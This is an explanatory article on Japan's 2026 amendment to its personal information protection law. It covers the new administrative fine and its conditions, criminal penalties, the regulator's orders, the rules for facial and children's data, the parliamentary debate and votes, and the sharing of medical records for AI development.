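The amendment gives the PPC the power to fine companies for the first time. It also widens the range of orders the PPC can issue, raises criminal penalties, and adds special rules for facial data and for children. The fine is the main sanction for companies that misuse data they obtained under the exemption.

### Enforcement under the old law

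The PPC could normally issue an order only if a company had ignored its recommendation without good reason and a serious infringement of people's rights was imminent. Uga told BUSINESS LAWYERS that these conditions were far too strict, and that observers abroad often describe Japanese laws as lacking teeth. Because of these conditions, the authorities rarely issued orders, let alone emergency orders, which need no recommendation.

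A company that received an order could avoid punishment by obeying it. According to PwC Legal Japan, criminal penalties applied if the company continued the violation after the order, and no administrative sanction took away what it had already earned. A broker could therefore sell a customer list for 50 million yen, stop when the PPC intervened, and keep the money, while the buyers kept the list.

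Under the Act, supplying or stealing a database of personal information for wrongful gain was an offence even without a prior order. But Uga says that police and prosecutors are so busy with ordinary crime that criminal penalties for breaking regulatory laws hardly function in Japan. Even after a conviction, the fine may be very small compared with the profit. One respondent to the PPC's 2025 consultation cited a business that had paid a criminal fine of 3 million yen under the law on door-to-door and similar sales but kept several billion yen in unjust gains.

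### What the administrative fine covers

According to Watanabe and colleagues, most members of the PPC's 2024 expert panel favoured fines, while business groups resisted them. The fine remained, but in a narrower form than the PPC had first considered.

Articles 148-3 to 148-17 contain the new system. Watanabe (渡邉) lists four kinds of conduct that can lead to a fine:

- **Helping someone who is likely to break the law or discriminate unfairly**, by giving them personal information or using it at their request. This covers part of the ban on improper use in Article 19. An example would be selling a list of elderly people who live alone to a buyer who is probably running a fraud.
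- **Acquiring personal information by deceit or other improper means**, in breach of Article 20(1), and using it.
- **Sharing personal data without consent** when no exception applies, in breach of Article 27(1).
- **Misusing data obtained under the exemption**, for instance by selling the records as they are instead of producing statistics, or by using them for another purpose at a profit.

This list omits several breaches that matter to AI developers. One is the breach of the new Article 30-3 that a contractor commits by training its own general model on a client's data. The PPC could fine the contractor only if the conduct also amounted to a listed breach, such as unlawful sharing. The list also omits ordinary use beyond a stated purpose and the collection of sensitive information without consent, an omission that critics raised in the Diet.

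Because of the last gap, a developer that never publishes the required notice can face a lighter penalty than one that publishes it and later misuses the data. Suppose two developers crawl the web for posts about illness. One publishes the notice that the exemption requires but later lets a client use the posts to find customers for a medicine, so it risks a fine for misusing the data. The other never publishes a notice, so the exemption doesn't apply and it has collected sensitive information unlawfully from the start. That breaks Article 20(2), which is not on the list, so the developer risks only an order unless it also used improper means or shared the data unlawfully.

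The conduct must also meet four further conditions, which PwC Legal Japan sets out:

- The company received money or something else of value for the violation, or for stopping it.
- It failed to take reasonable care to prevent the violation.
- The harm to people's rights and interests was significant.
- The violation affected more than 1,000 people.

Payment for stopping would include the fees charged by a website that publishes the names of people who have gone bankrupt and makes them pay for removal.

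The payment condition limits the fine in AI cases. If a developer misuses a retailer's records to target advertising for a client, the client's fee is easy to identify. But if it uses the same records to improve its own product, nobody has paid it for the misuse, and it would be hard to say how much of its later revenue came from those records. Watanabe expects officials to struggle to identify and estimate the gain from a violation.

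### How much a company would pay

The basic fine equals the money or other benefit that the company received for the violation or for ending it. A Cabinet Order will set the calculation method. According to Watanabe's account of the promulgated Act, a company pays more if the PPC has fined it before and less if it reports its own violation, but he does not give the percentages.

Suppose a firm sells data on 20,000 people, well above the 1,000-person threshold, for 50 million yen without their consent. If the firm failed to take proper care and the harm was significant, the basic fine would be 50 million yen, or 2,500 yen per person. A previous fine would raise that amount, and reporting the sale to the PPC would lower it.

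A firm that sells data on 900 people pays no administrative fine, whatever the price. It would keep 2.25 million yen if it charged 2,500 yen a person, or 50 million yen if a buyer would pay that much, perhaps for the medical histories of 900 wealthy patients. The PPC could still order the firm to stop, and prosecutors could bring charges if the sale was a crime. The firm might also try to avoid the fine by selling a larger database in batches of 900. Whether that works will depend on how the PPC decides what counts as one violation.

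The European Union's GDPR allows far higher fines. For the most serious breaches, including processing data without a legal ground, Article 83 allows regulators to fine a company up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. The table applies both laws to the sale of 20,000 people's data, at 180 yen to the euro.

| Seller's worldwide turnover | Basic fine under the APPI | Maximum under the GDPR |
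| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion yen | 50 million yen | 3.6 billion yen |
| 100 billion yen | 50 million yen | 4 billion yen |
| 1 trillion yen | 50 million yen | 40 billion yen |

The last column shows the maximum fine a regulator could impose, and the actual fine would probably be much lower. Uga says the same of the EU and China, which both base their ceilings on turnover, but argues that a high ceiling still deters companies because they have to plan for the worst case. Under the Japanese system, the seller can calculate its worst case from the invoice, apart from any increase for a previous fine.

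A fine equal to the gain deters only a seller that is fairly sure the PPC will catch it. If the chance of being caught is one in five, the seller in the example earns 50 million yen and loses an average of 10 million in fines. At those odds, the fine would have to be 250 million yen to cancel out the gain on average.

The PPC has asked for the 2027 tax reform to stop companies from deducting the fine from their taxable income, and a parallel request covers local taxes. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the seller would pay 15 million yen in tax on its 50 million yen. If it could deduct the fine, it would owe no tax on the sale and break even. If it can't, it ends up 15 million yen worse off than if it had never sold the data. The PPC argues that allowing the deduction would defeat the purpose of the fine, as it would under other Japanese laws with similar fines.

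The fine won't apply to conduct before the new rules take effect. But a company that continues an old scheme afterwards can be fined for the later conduct, according to a guide to the April bill by Watanabe's firm, 三宅法律事務所 (2026).

### When the recipient lies

Suppose the retailer from the earlier example receives 20 million yen from the developer for its 100,000 loyalty-card records. The developer says it will use them to train a forecasting model, but it builds a profile of each customer instead. Because the developer's purpose was never purely statistical, the exemption does not cover the transfer, and the retailer has probably shared personal data without consent.

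When members of the upper house asked about a provider in this position, the government replied that the answer would depend on the facts. A provider that took due care would probably avoid the fine, but one that simply accepted the recipient's explanation could have to pay it.

Watanabe turns this answer into a list of steps for providers. Before the transfer, the retailer should get a written statement from the developer covering its purpose, the data it needs, its organisation, and its ability to conceal or protect personal details. The retailer should review the statement and record its review. The contract should give the retailer rights to inspect and withdraw, and require the developer to report and correct problems. After the transfer, the retailer should regularly compare what the developer does with what the two companies have published.

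A careful retailer might notice a lie before signing, for example if a developer says it wants to forecast umbrella sales by district but insists on receiving phone numbers. A lie is harder to discover afterwards, because the records are on the developer's servers. The retailer could ask to see the finished model, the list of people with access to the data, or logs of what the developer's staff have exported, but none of these would reveal a hidden second copy.

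The government said the standard of care will depend on the size of the business and the nature, amount and handling of the data, and it promised guidelines. A small clinic probably won't need the same review team as a national pharmacy chain, though its data may be just as sensitive. PwC Legal Japan notes that the test covers the whole period of the violation, so a check before signing may not be enough if the provider later ignores signs of misuse. It adds that lacking a proper compliance system could count heavily against a company.

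If the retailer is liable, its basic fine would be the 20 million yen it received. If it had supplied the records for free, there would apparently be no fine, however careless it had been, because there would be no payment to take away. This matters for hospitals and charities that share data free of charge. They could still receive an order, but they might not be fined even if patients were harmed.

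The developer could be in more serious trouble than the retailer. It obtained the records by deceit, which breaks Article 20(1), and it may also have committed the new crime of improper acquisition.

### Criminal penalties

The new offence, in Article 180, applies to anyone who obtains personal information by deception, violence or threats, or by interfering with the holder's control over it. Prosecutors must also prove that the person wanted to make a wrongful gain or cause harm. Watanabe explains that until now, the Act's criminal provisions applied only when someone supplied or stole the information, so a person who tricked a company into handing over its customer list could avoid criminal liability under the Act for obtaining it.

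Some crawlers could count as interfering with the holder's control. The law firm 三宅法律事務所 suggests that such interference may include bypassing access controls or login procedures, misusing a work computer, and exploiting a weakness in a system. Downloading an open web page involves none of these. If a crawler used a stolen password to copy a patients' forum, however, its developer would have to argue that it wasn't seeking a wrongful gain. It is unclear how courts would treat a developer that ignores a site's terms of use but breaks no technical barrier.

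The amendment also extends the existing offence of supplying or stealing a database. Previously the offender had to be seeking a wrongful gain, but now intending to harm someone is enough. An employee who leaks a customer list to take revenge on an employer, or gives a woman's address to her stalker, can commit the offence without earning anything.

The two accounts from Watanabe's firm give the same old maximum penalties for this offence but different new ones. The Diet passed the government's bill unchanged, so an amendment cannot explain the difference, and at least one account must be wrong.

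| Offence | Old maximum | New maximum in the firm's April guide | New maximum in Watanabe's July newsletter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A business supplies or steals a database (Article 178) | 1 year in prison or a fine of 500,000 yen | 3 years or 5 million yen | 2 years or 1 million yen |
| A public official does the same (Article 179) | 1 year or 500,000 yen | 3 years or 5 million yen | 2 years or 1 million yen |
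| Improper acquisition (Article 180) | No separate offence | 1 year or 1 million yen | 2 years or 1 million yen |

According to the April guide, the maximum penalty under Article 176 for officials who disclose secret personal information also rises, from two years in prison or a fine of 1 million yen to three years or 2 million yen.

The law also adds rules on opt-out sharing, enforced by a smaller penalty. The provider must now ask who the recipient is and why it wants the data. A recipient that lies faces a non-criminal penalty of up to 100,000 yen. That sum alone would hardly deter a broker buying a list worth millions, but the same lie might also count as improper acquisition.

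Some of the criminal provisions start in January 2027, before the exemption and the administrative fine.

### Orders and requests to other companies

The PPC will be able to issue an ordinary order when serious harm to people's rights is likely, without waiting until it is imminent, and an emergency order once it is imminent. Uga welcomes both changes but would also have dropped the rule that a recommendation normally comes first. Once personal information is online, nobody can be sure of removing it completely, so a delay of even a few weeks can make an order useless. The PPC could still give informal advice where that was enough.

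Under the amended Article 148, the PPC can also order a company that broke the law to notify the people affected, publish what happened, or take other steps to protect them. 三宅法律事務所 writes that an order could specify whom to notify, what to tell them and by when. If the PPC found that the developer had built profiles of the retailer's 100,000 customers, it could order the developer to notify all of them.

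Article 148-2 deals with companies that help a violation continue, often without breaking the law themselves. The PPC can ask a hosting or cloud company to take steps to stop the violation, and Uga says the PPC can also make requests to search services. If an overseas website published stolen medical records and ignored an order, the PPC could ask the server company to take the site down and search engines to remove it from their results. The PPC could presumably also ask a cloud company to stop storing records that an AI developer had obtained unlawfully.

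These are only requests, but Uga thinks the Act should have allowed orders, because such companies indirectly support violations that could seriously harm people. If the PPC turned out to be mistaken, a hosting company that complied might face a claim from its customer, and an order would give it a stronger defence. 三宅法律事務所 says it is unclear how far companies have to comply and how a request affects their civil liability.

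### Faces, children and contact details

The amendment creates a category called specific biometric personal information, which mainly means facial feature data. A business produces this data when it measures someone's eyes, nose and mouth and converts the measurements into a code that can identify that person. The data is subject to special rules because a camera can easily collect the measurements without the person noticing, and because people can't change their faces the way they can change a password.

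The category doesn't include ordinary photographs or software that counts people in a station without identifying them. Training an image generator on street photographs therefore doesn't bring a developer under these rules just because the photographs contain faces, but converting those faces into codes to build a recognition system does.

A business in the second position has to tell people who it is, that it handles facial data, which features it uses and why, and how they can make requests. Watanabe says that a sign reading "face recognition in use" will not be enough. The business can't share the data through an opt-out procedure. When someone asks it to stop using their data, it may first have to scan that person's face to find the right record. The government told the Diet that the business may do this temporarily, and only for the deletion.

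The ban on opt-out sharing still allows sharing with consent or under the Act's other exceptions. On the wording alone, a shop could give facial data to a developer for statistical processing under the exemption, unless Commission rules prevent it.

A business that needs consent from a child under 16, or has to notify one, must normally deal with a parent or other legal representative. Businesses and representatives must prioritize the child's best interests. The government chose 16 partly because that is the age at which witnesses can take an oath in civil cases, and partly because EU countries may set their own age limit from 13 to 16.

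A chatbot company that relies on consent to share teenagers' conversations will have to get that consent from the parents of users under 16. If it can use the exemption instead, it needs no consent from the child or the parent, but it must still consider the child's best interests. The right to have a child's data deleted covers only what the Act calls retained personal data, which broadly means searchable records that the business has the power to correct or delete. A parent can probably use this right for data in a child's chatbot account, but perhaps not for a comment among billions of crawled pages.

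Companies also have to find out which users are under 16 without collecting more information than they need, such as copies of identity documents. The government says no single method suits every service and plans to give examples in guidelines.

When Diet members raised the case of an abusive parent, the government replied that a parent can consent for a child unless a court has removed or suspended parental authority. Uga wants specific rules for cases where the parent's and child's interests conflict. He points out that some local ordinances used to require the child's consent as well as the parent's in such cases.

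A third new category covers information that can be used to contact someone, such as a phone number, an email address or a cookie ID, even if it does not identify them. Businesses may not acquire this information by improper means or use it in ways that encourage unlawful or unjust acts. Watanabe warns that developers who scrape such details from public sites will have to consider how they got them, for instance whether they registered under a false identity or bypassed an access control. Breaking these rules does not in itself lead to an administrative fine.

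### Why critics call the fine too weak

Uga mainly objects that a company cannot be fined for poor security, even if it leaks the data of millions of people. A firm could spend almost nothing on security, undercut its competitors, suffer a huge leak and still keep the money it saved. He thinks this will seem unfair to companies that pay for proper protection. The GDPR allows regulators to fine companies for inadequate security.

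A recipient that obtains medical histories under the exemption can face a fine for selling them, but not for leaving them on an unprotected server where a thief takes them. The theft may harm patients more than a sale to one buyer would.

The government gave the Diet two reasons for excluding security failures from the fines. First, these failures range from deliberate neglect to honest mistakes, so fining them all alike would be disproportionate. Second, it is hard to calculate how much a company saved by neglecting security. The first reason is a good argument against fining every leak, but a weaker one against fining gross neglect, because the Act already excuses companies that took reasonable care. The second applies only because the fine is based on gains, since a fine based on turnover or the number of victims would not require calculating the savings.

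The government also said it had to make a "small start" because this was the APPI's first fine. It promised to examine the fine's amount and conditions in the review the Act requires every three years. The upper house committee also asked for continued study of both. If the fine takes effect in July 2028, the first review would fall around July 2031, and any stronger fine would then need another bill.

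Businesses argued that stricter rules would greatly affect their daily work. In the 2025 consultation, one respondent asked the PPC to study actual conditions and the likely effects before tightening the rules, and another asked it not to burden companies excessively. The lower house committee shared this worry and asked for clear guidelines so that businesses would not become too cautious. The final conditions address much of this objection because they exclude small cases, minor harm and companies that took reasonable care.

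**Group lawsuits.** The PPC had also considered letting certified consumer organisations sue companies to stop violations and to recover compensation for many victims at once. This would have helped people whose individual losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. If a broker sold a customer's shopping records for 2,500 yen, that customer would be unlikely to hire a lawyer, but an organisation could sue on behalf of all 20,000 customers.

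Business groups feared a wave of abusive lawsuits, and the government left the proposal out of the bill. It says it is still working out how such a system would fit with existing consumer law. Uga regrets the decision and considers the fear unfounded:

- Businesses and officials expected abusive lawsuits under the law on access to government information, but people have filed fewer than 20 cases a year on average.
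- Consumer organisations already have the power to seek injunctions in other fields, and they file about five such lawsuits a year.
- They file about one case a year under the procedure for establishing a company's liability to many consumers.
- In 2015 the Diet made individuals' rights under the APPI enforceable in court. Businesses expected a flood of claims then too, and none has come in nearly ten years.

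These figures make a flood of lawsuits look unlikely. They also suggest that group lawsuits might have added less enforcement than their supporters hoped. Uga himself says that people now worry more about how little organisations use the existing procedures. But even a few cases a year could matter, given how rarely the PPC has issued orders.

Uga's other argument for group lawsuits is that the PPC, with about 240 staff, cannot catch every violation. The PPC will now also have to investigate violations that could lead to fines, handle new kinds of data and supervise companies that use the exemption. Committees in both houses asked the government to increase the PPC's staff and budget.

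The fines will be hardest to enforce against foreign companies. The government told the Diet that it would deliver payment orders abroad through Japanese consulates and could seize a company's assets in Japan if it didn't pay, but admitted that collecting the money would be difficult if the company had no assets there. A large AI company with Japanese customers probably has bank accounts in Japan or is owed money by customers there. A small overseas data broker may have neither, and can sell records collected in Japan without opening an office there.

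## The debate and votes in parliament, May to July 2026

The Diet passed the government's bill without amendment after two months of debate. Opposition members focused on the exemption, especially as it affected medical histories. A committee in each house adopted a list of 14 requests about how the government should apply the law.

### Two months in the Diet

The upper house adopted the bill on 10 July 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *House of Councillors adopted Bill amending Act on Protection of Personal Information* (2026) records. Some English-language websites instead date the law to April, when the cabinet approved the bill. Watanabe (渡邉) gives the main dates, citing the two houses' records.

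| Date | Stage | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May | Lower house committee questions the government | The government confirms that the exemption can cover unpublished medical histories with names |
| 14 May | Lower house committee hears outside experts | |
| 21 May | Lower house committee votes | Bill passes; five groups sponsor a supplementary resolution |
| 26 May | Lower house plenary | Bill passes |
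| 17 June | Upper house committee begins its questions | |
| 19 June | Upper house committee hears outside experts | Some experts criticise the exemption |
| 24 June | Upper house committee asks further questions | |
| 8 July | Upper house committee votes | Amendment fails, bill passes; seven groups sponsor a resolution |
| 10 July | Upper house plenary | Bill becomes law |

The government's answer on 12 May shaped the rest of the debate. On 27 May, a day after the lower house passed the bill, Akira Nagatsuma of the opposition Centrist Reform Alliance raised the answer again in a different committee. According to the monthly business magazine FACTA (*「個情法」改悪*, 2026), he accused the digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, of doing whatever businesses told him, and questioned whether he was fit to be the minister responsible for the PPC.

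### How the parties voted

The governing coalition of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and the Japan Innovation Party (Ishin) supported the bill. Two opposition parties, the Democratic Party for the People and Team Mirai, also supported it. Team Mirai is a small party that an AI engineer founded in 2025.

The main opponents belonged to different parties in each house. Lower house members of the Constitutional Democratic Party and Komeito had formed the Centrist Reform Alliance in early 2026, while their upper house colleagues stayed in their original parties.

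| Party | Vote | Main arguments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LDP and Ishin | For | Japan needs to make more use of data, with clear rules and effective enforcement |
| Democratic Party for the People | For | Similar, with concerns about foreign companies and the profiling of children |
| Team Mirai | For | Similar to the coalition |
| Centrist Reform Alliance (lower house) | Against | Companies should not get sensitive information, especially medical data, without consent |
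| Constitutional Democratic Party and Komeito (upper house) | Against | The exemption should not cover sensitive information |
| Japanese Communist Party | Against | Consent is part of the right to privacy; the bill does nothing about profiling, and its fines are weak |
| Sanseito | Against | Digital sovereignty and economic security |

Jiji Press' *Japan Lower House OKs Bill to Revise Personal Info Protection Law* reported the lower house's approval of the bill on 26 May. In the upper house, Reiwa Shinsengumi, the Social Democratic Party and the small group Okinawa no Kaze also voted against the bill, according to *個人情報侵害に道* (2026) in the Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata.

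Akahata's *個人情報保護法改定案が可決* (2026) reported that the Communist member Mikishi Daimon spoke against the bill just before the committee vote on 8 July. He argued that people's right to control information about themselves follows from the constitutional right to privacy, so officials cannot simply decide that consent is unnecessary.

That argument has two problems. The Diet, rather than officials, removed the consent requirement, although the PPC's rules will decide which activities qualify. In 2008 the Supreme Court recognised a freedom not to have one's personal information disclosed to third parties without good reason, which is narrower than a right of control. The government could say that developing AI is a good reason, especially if the results reveal nothing about anyone. Daimon's supporters could reply that handing a named medical history to a company is already a disclosure, whatever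 the company produces from it.

### The defeated amendment

On 8 July the Constitutional Democrats, Komeito and Okinawa no Kaze proposed an amendment to exclude sensitive information from the exemption. Under the amendment, companies could still have shared purchase histories or location data for statistical processing without consent, but not diagnoses or criminal records. The committee voted it down.

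The case for the amendment rested on the harm that exposing sensitive information can cause. A patient whose named psychiatric history leaks can't make people forget it, and neither an administrative fine nor a PPC order would help her much. The APPI already protected sensitive information more strictly than other personal data, too. For example, companies may not share it through the opt-out procedure, so it was odd to let them share it under the exemption on nearly the same terms as ordinary sales records.

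Some members had already proposed milder safeguards. Watanabe recounts that in the lower house, members of the Centrist Reform Alliance asked for companies to remove names and addresses from medical histories before sharing them. An LDP member also suggested additions to the basic rules, including separate guidelines for fields such as medicine and a recommendation to use privacy-enhancing technologies. The government preferred to handle these matters through Commission rules and guidelines.

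The case against the amendment was strongest for data from the web. The amendment would have left Article 30-2(1) with no purpose, because that provision covers only public sensitive information. It would also have put developers that use web crawlers back in OpenAI's position when the PPC warned it in 2023. Two days after the lower house vote, emeritus professor Katsuya Uga told BUSINESS LAWYERS that the exemption was the main point of the whole deregulation, and he gave the crawler problem as the first reason for the exemption.

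The amendment would also have affected companies that were not trying to collect health data. For example, a customer who calls a shop to return a coat may mention that she has lost weight during chemotherapy. The shop would have had to find and remove that remark, or get her consent, before sharing its call transcripts.

The exemption is most dangerous when hospitals and other organisations share unpublished records, so its opponents had the better argument there. Its supporters had the better argument about collecting public pages, where developers have the greatest practical need for it. An amendment that excluded only unpublished sensitive information would have answered most of the objections about patients' records without stopping crawlers. But it would still have made many medical AI projects depend on consent or another exception, which the government wanted to avoid.

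### Profiling

Profiling means analysing data about a person to judge or predict something about them, such as their income, health or political views. The exemption does not cover profiling, because the result is about an individual. But the bill contained no general rules on profiling, and critics wanted the Diet to regulate it whatever its legal basis.

Suppose a developer uses the exemption to study which purchases are common among followers of a particular religion. The finding describes a large group, so the work may qualify as statistical processing. A bookshop then buys the resulting model and uses it to guess the religion of each of its customers. The exemption doesn't cover this use, but the ordinary rules might allow it if the shop's stated purpose is broad enough.

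The APPI's special protection for sensitive information may not help those customers either. Under the PPC's guidelines, information that merely suggests a sensitive fact, such as the purchase of a religious book, is not sensitive. A company that guesses someone's beliefs from such information could argue that it has not acquired sensitive information, even if the guess is correct.

Diet members gave the example of an AI system that links parents' income to their children's school results, which schools or companies could use to treat some children worse. The government again relied on the existing ban on improper use, which it said could cover AI that leads to unlawful discrimination. The ban would help in a clear case, such as an employer who rejects every applicant the software classifies as a member of a religious minority. It is less useful when a company shows some people worse offers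 and they never find out.

On 17 June Daimon urged the government to legislate to limit human rights violations by AI rather than leave the matter to companies, according to Akahata's *ＡＩの人権侵害 規制を* (2026). Both committees were more cautious in their resolutions, which noted reports that companies can now infer people's beliefs from the advertisements they view and the things they buy, and asked the government to keep studying how other countries regulate this.

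### The companion bill on government data

The Diet debated a second bill alongside the APPI amendment and passed both on the same day. The second bill lets approved businesses request government-held data. Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026) gives the example of a company that uses official map data to develop self-driving cars.

The Cabinet Secretariat explains the procedure in its outline of the law, *情報通信技術を活用した行政の推進等に関する法律及び情報処理の促進に関する法律の一部を改正する法律（概要）*:

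1. The prime minister issues guidelines on which fields have priority and how businesses must protect the data.
2. A business submits a plan for a project that would make life more convenient for the public. It may combine government data with private companies' data.
3. The responsible minister decides whether to certify the plan. The PPC and other agencies can advise on whether it complies with the APPI and other laws.
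4. Once it has the certificate, the business can ask ministries for the data it needs.

The law must take effect within 18 months of promulgation. On 7 July, three days before the law passed, Matsumoto told the government's council on digital reform that officials would consult interested parties when they drew up the guidelines (*デジタル行財政改革担当大臣提出資料*, 2026).

A company that wants data under the companion law must first convince a minister that its plan is sound, whereas under the exemption it can receive named medical histories from another company without anyone's approval. Members of the Centrist Reform Alliance pointed to a similar contrast with the special law on medical data, which also relies on certification. The government replied that certification would create a barrier to entry and defeat the exemption's purpose of getting more data into use.

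The Alliance voted for the companion bill. Its members don't seem to have objected to businesses using more data, as long as someone checked the businesses first. Sanseito opposed both bills.

### Foreign companies and digital sovereignty

Matsumoto had defended the exemption partly because it would help Japan's own AI models, but foreign companies can also use it and can apply for certification under the companion law. In both cases they need a system for complying with Japanese law.

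Members of Sanseito and the Democratic Party for the People asked whether companies with links to foreign intelligence services could obtain Japanese data in this way. They also raised the fear that Japan would become a "digital colony" that supplies data to foreign companies and then buys the resulting services. Some asked whether Japan needed an equivalent of the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who work for foreign governments to register and disclose what they do.

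The government said it would not hand over its own data where this would harm the public interest. It was not planning to refuse data to companies from countries that deny similar data to Japanese companies.

Other parties shared Sanseito's fear of dependence. In December 2024, when the upper house amended the same law on digital administration, five groups including the LDP and the Constitutional Democrats sponsored a resolution about the government's reliance on foreign cloud companies. It asked the government to support Japanese providers and prepare for foreign states demanding access to its data, as the Constitutional Democratic member Makiko Kishi records in *2024年12月23日 参議院地方創生及びデジタル社会の形成等に関する特別委員会 会議録抄* (岸, 2025). The following April, a lower house committee raised a similar concern about AI in its resolution on the AI Promotion Act, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議* (2025), noting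 that most generative AI services in Japan come from abroad.

The intelligence risk and the economic risk need different remedies. Checks on a company's ownership could keep out some firms that work for a hostile state, but they would not stop a law-abiding US developer from building a better Japanese-language model than its Japanese rivals can. The exemption gives every developer easier access to data, and those with the most computing power may benefit most. The law gives Japanese developers no advantage over foreign ones.

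### Two lists of requests

The supplementary resolutions have the same 14 headings, but the upper house committee rewrote several of the requests after hearing more evidence. The table compares the ones that matter most for AI.

| Subject | Lower house committee, 21 May | Upper house committee, 8 July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Re-identification | Make sure that nobody can identify individuals by matching the data with other information | The same, and take full account of the risk that AI models identify people or infer sensitive information about them |
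| Meaning of statistical processing | Take care that a restrictive interpretation does not narrow the exemption | Take care that the term is interpreted properly, in view of foreign laws such as the GDPR |
| Public notices | The PPC should keep track of them and publish necessary information | The PPC should monitor them, including those of foreign companies, and demand reports where appropriate |
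| Sensitive information | Ensure security and the supervision of contractors | Make its use under the exemption a priority for PPC supervision, and clarify the rules for medical records |
| Profiling | Continue to study regulation | The same |
| Privacy-enhancing technologies | Consider incentives | The same, and research the technologies and promote their use |

The upper house committee's most important addition was to ask the government to consider what an AI model itself might reveal. The lower house committee had mainly considered whether someone could identify people by comparing data with other sources. By July, witnesses had argued that training a model does not anonymise the data. Watanabe concludes that companies will have to test their models' outputs as well as clean their training data.

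The second request changed between May and July. In May the committee asked officials not to interpret the exemption too narrowly. In July the other committee asked them only to interpret it properly, and mentioned protecting individuals' rights alongside the worry that companies would become too cautious. A developer in a borderline case, such as training a model that will later score job applicants, could cite the May version in its favour, but would find much less support in the July version.

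### Voting against the bill and for the resolution

The Centrist Reform Alliance voted against the APPI bill on 21 May and, the same day, co-sponsored the resolution with four parties that had voted for the bill. A party can do both because a committee votes on the resolution separately, after it has passed the bill. In the December 2024 case, 岸 introduced the resolution immediately after the vote and read it aloud on behalf of all five sponsors.

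By then the opposition has lost the main vote, but by joining it can still bargain over the wording and get some of its demands into an official document. The Alliance got requests on profiling and group lawsuits included. In return, it endorsed the warning against interpreting the exemption too narrowly, which does not fit well with its speeches.

More opponents of the bill seem to have done the same in the upper house. Akahata lists only four parties that voted for the bill in the committee, but seven groups sponsored the resolution, so at least three of those groups had probably voted against the bill.

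### What the resolutions can achieve

A supplementary resolution states what a committee wants the government to do, but it isn't part of the Act, and the government can legally turn down its requests. The PPC can't fine a company for ignoring the resolution, and a patient can't go to court over the government's failure to follow it.

Ministers customarily promise to respect these resolutions, and members can ask them in later sessions what they have done. That pressure works best when a request is specific. Members will easily see whether the government has revised the guidelines on medical records, but the government could satisfy the request to "continue studying" profiling by holding one or two meetings.

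The PPC is independent, so the minister cannot dictate the content of the Commission rules. Both committees acknowledged this in their first request, asking the government to respect the PPC's independence and to make sure that the rules reflect the views of the public and the groups concerned.

Watanabe nevertheless treats the upper house resolution as a sign of what the rules will contain. In his view, the Diet refused to put a safeguard for sensitive information into the Act and then left the task to the resolution, the rules and the guidelines. Some early evidence supports this view. In October, the PPC secretariat's paper on the draft rules proposed that recipients should take steps to prevent anyone from restoring the original data, and that notices should be easy to search. But the government had already promised during the debate to make rules against restoring data, so the PPC might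 have proposed them anyway.

### Reactions outside the Diet

Eight **business groups**, including Keidanren and the Japan Association of New Economy, sent their main demands to the PPC in April 2024, about two years before the debate. This is according to *個人情報の保護に関する法律等の一部を改正する法律案の廃案を求める意見書*, a motion that four Otsu city councillors put forward on 3 July 2026. The groups reportedly asked for looser consent rules, less work when they report data leaks, and no fines or group lawsuits. If this is accurate, they got most of what they wanted, though the bill did include a fine. However, the councillors were campaigning against the bill and had reason to emphasise the influence of business.

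Consumer groups had wanted fines and group lawsuits. They got fines in a limited form, and each resolution included a request to keep studying group lawsuits.

Local politicians took up the bill in several places. A petitioner in Tottori asked the prefectural assembly to oppose it and, if it passed, to call for the old law's return. The assembly refused on 29 June. According to its *審議結果速報* (2026), a committee member had argued that the law would limit the data to statistical purposes, impose strict security duties on recipients and have the PPC supervise them rigorously. The PPC had not yet drafted the rules on which much of that supervision depends.

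A councillor in Shiroi, near Tokyo, feared that data collected for AI could leak to the loosely organised gangs behind many recent frauds and robberies. The draft opinion, *個人情報提供にあたり本人の承諾を得ることを求める意見書（案）* (2026), called for consent whenever anyone shares personal information. That would be much stricter than the old law, which allowed sharing without consent in emergencies and for academic research.

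Some of the press fiercely criticised the bill. FACTA complained that such an important change had gone ahead almost unnoticed by the public, and predicted that data would be used to rate people and discriminate against them. It reported in a subheading that the Japan Medical Association had called the plan "extremely dangerous". An unnamed respondent to the PPC's 2025 consultation had used the same words about medical records. Akahata called the bill a serious violation of privacy in its 25 June editorial, *許されぬ本人同意抜きの提供* (2026).

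**Academics and lawyers** were more divided. In the BUSINESS LAWYERS interview, Uga described the bill as an attempt to balance regulation and deregulation. He most welcomed the stronger enforcement powers, though he considered them incomplete. Watanabe urged companies to treat the exemption as an additional route with strict conditions, not as a relaxation of the rules. This is sound advice for companies, but the people whose data is used lose a right to refuse. On 1 September, after the bill had become law, Meiji University professor Harumichi Yuasa warned in *「個人情報保護法改正」でAI開発は進むが･･･* (2026), an article in the business magazine Toyo Keizai, that using data without consent would increase the risk of privacy violations and crime.

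No pollster appears to have published a national survey on the exemption, before or after the vote. Some people objected strongly in petitions and articles, but the people who write these tend to be those who care most, so their views are a poor guide to whether most patients or shoppers would let a developer use their records.

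## Medical records and health AI

The opposition voted against the bill mainly because of medical records. Hospitals could already share these records for research and AI with the patient's consent, under an exception for academic research, or through a special law that lets certified companies collect them. The exemption adds a fourth way, with fewer checks on who receives the records.

### Consent and the research exception

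A named person's diagnosis is sensitive information, so a hospital ordinarily needs consent to collect or share it. Patients don't sign a form for this in everyday care. Tomohiro Kuroda of Kyoto University Hospital explains in *医療情報基本法待望論* (黒田, 2025) that hospitals rely on implied consent for treatment, and for their own administration and staff training. Patients expect a doctor to record their symptoms, but they have no reason to expect an AI company to read the record.

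The amendment widens the exceptions for saving lives and for public health. Previously, these applied only where consent was difficult to get, and the PPC interpreted that strictly. According to *次の「有事」にどう備えるか* (2026), a set of slides on the Tokyo Foundation's website, the PPC's examples were that the hospital had no way to contact the patient, or that finding the patient would cost an enormous amount and there was no time. Ochiai (2026), in *Japan's 2025–2026 reforms of health data, AI and clinical research*, expects the wider exceptions to matter for pandemic response and large public-health studies, where asking everyone for consent has proved unworkable.

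The research exception is broader. Under Article 27(1), which the PPC's March 2026 slides reproduce, an academic research institution can share personal data with a partner in joint research. Other organisations can give data to such an institution if it needs the data for research. In either case, the sharing must not unjustly infringe the patients' rights. Kuroda says that hospitals following the government's ethics guidelines let patients opt out of this kind of sharing.

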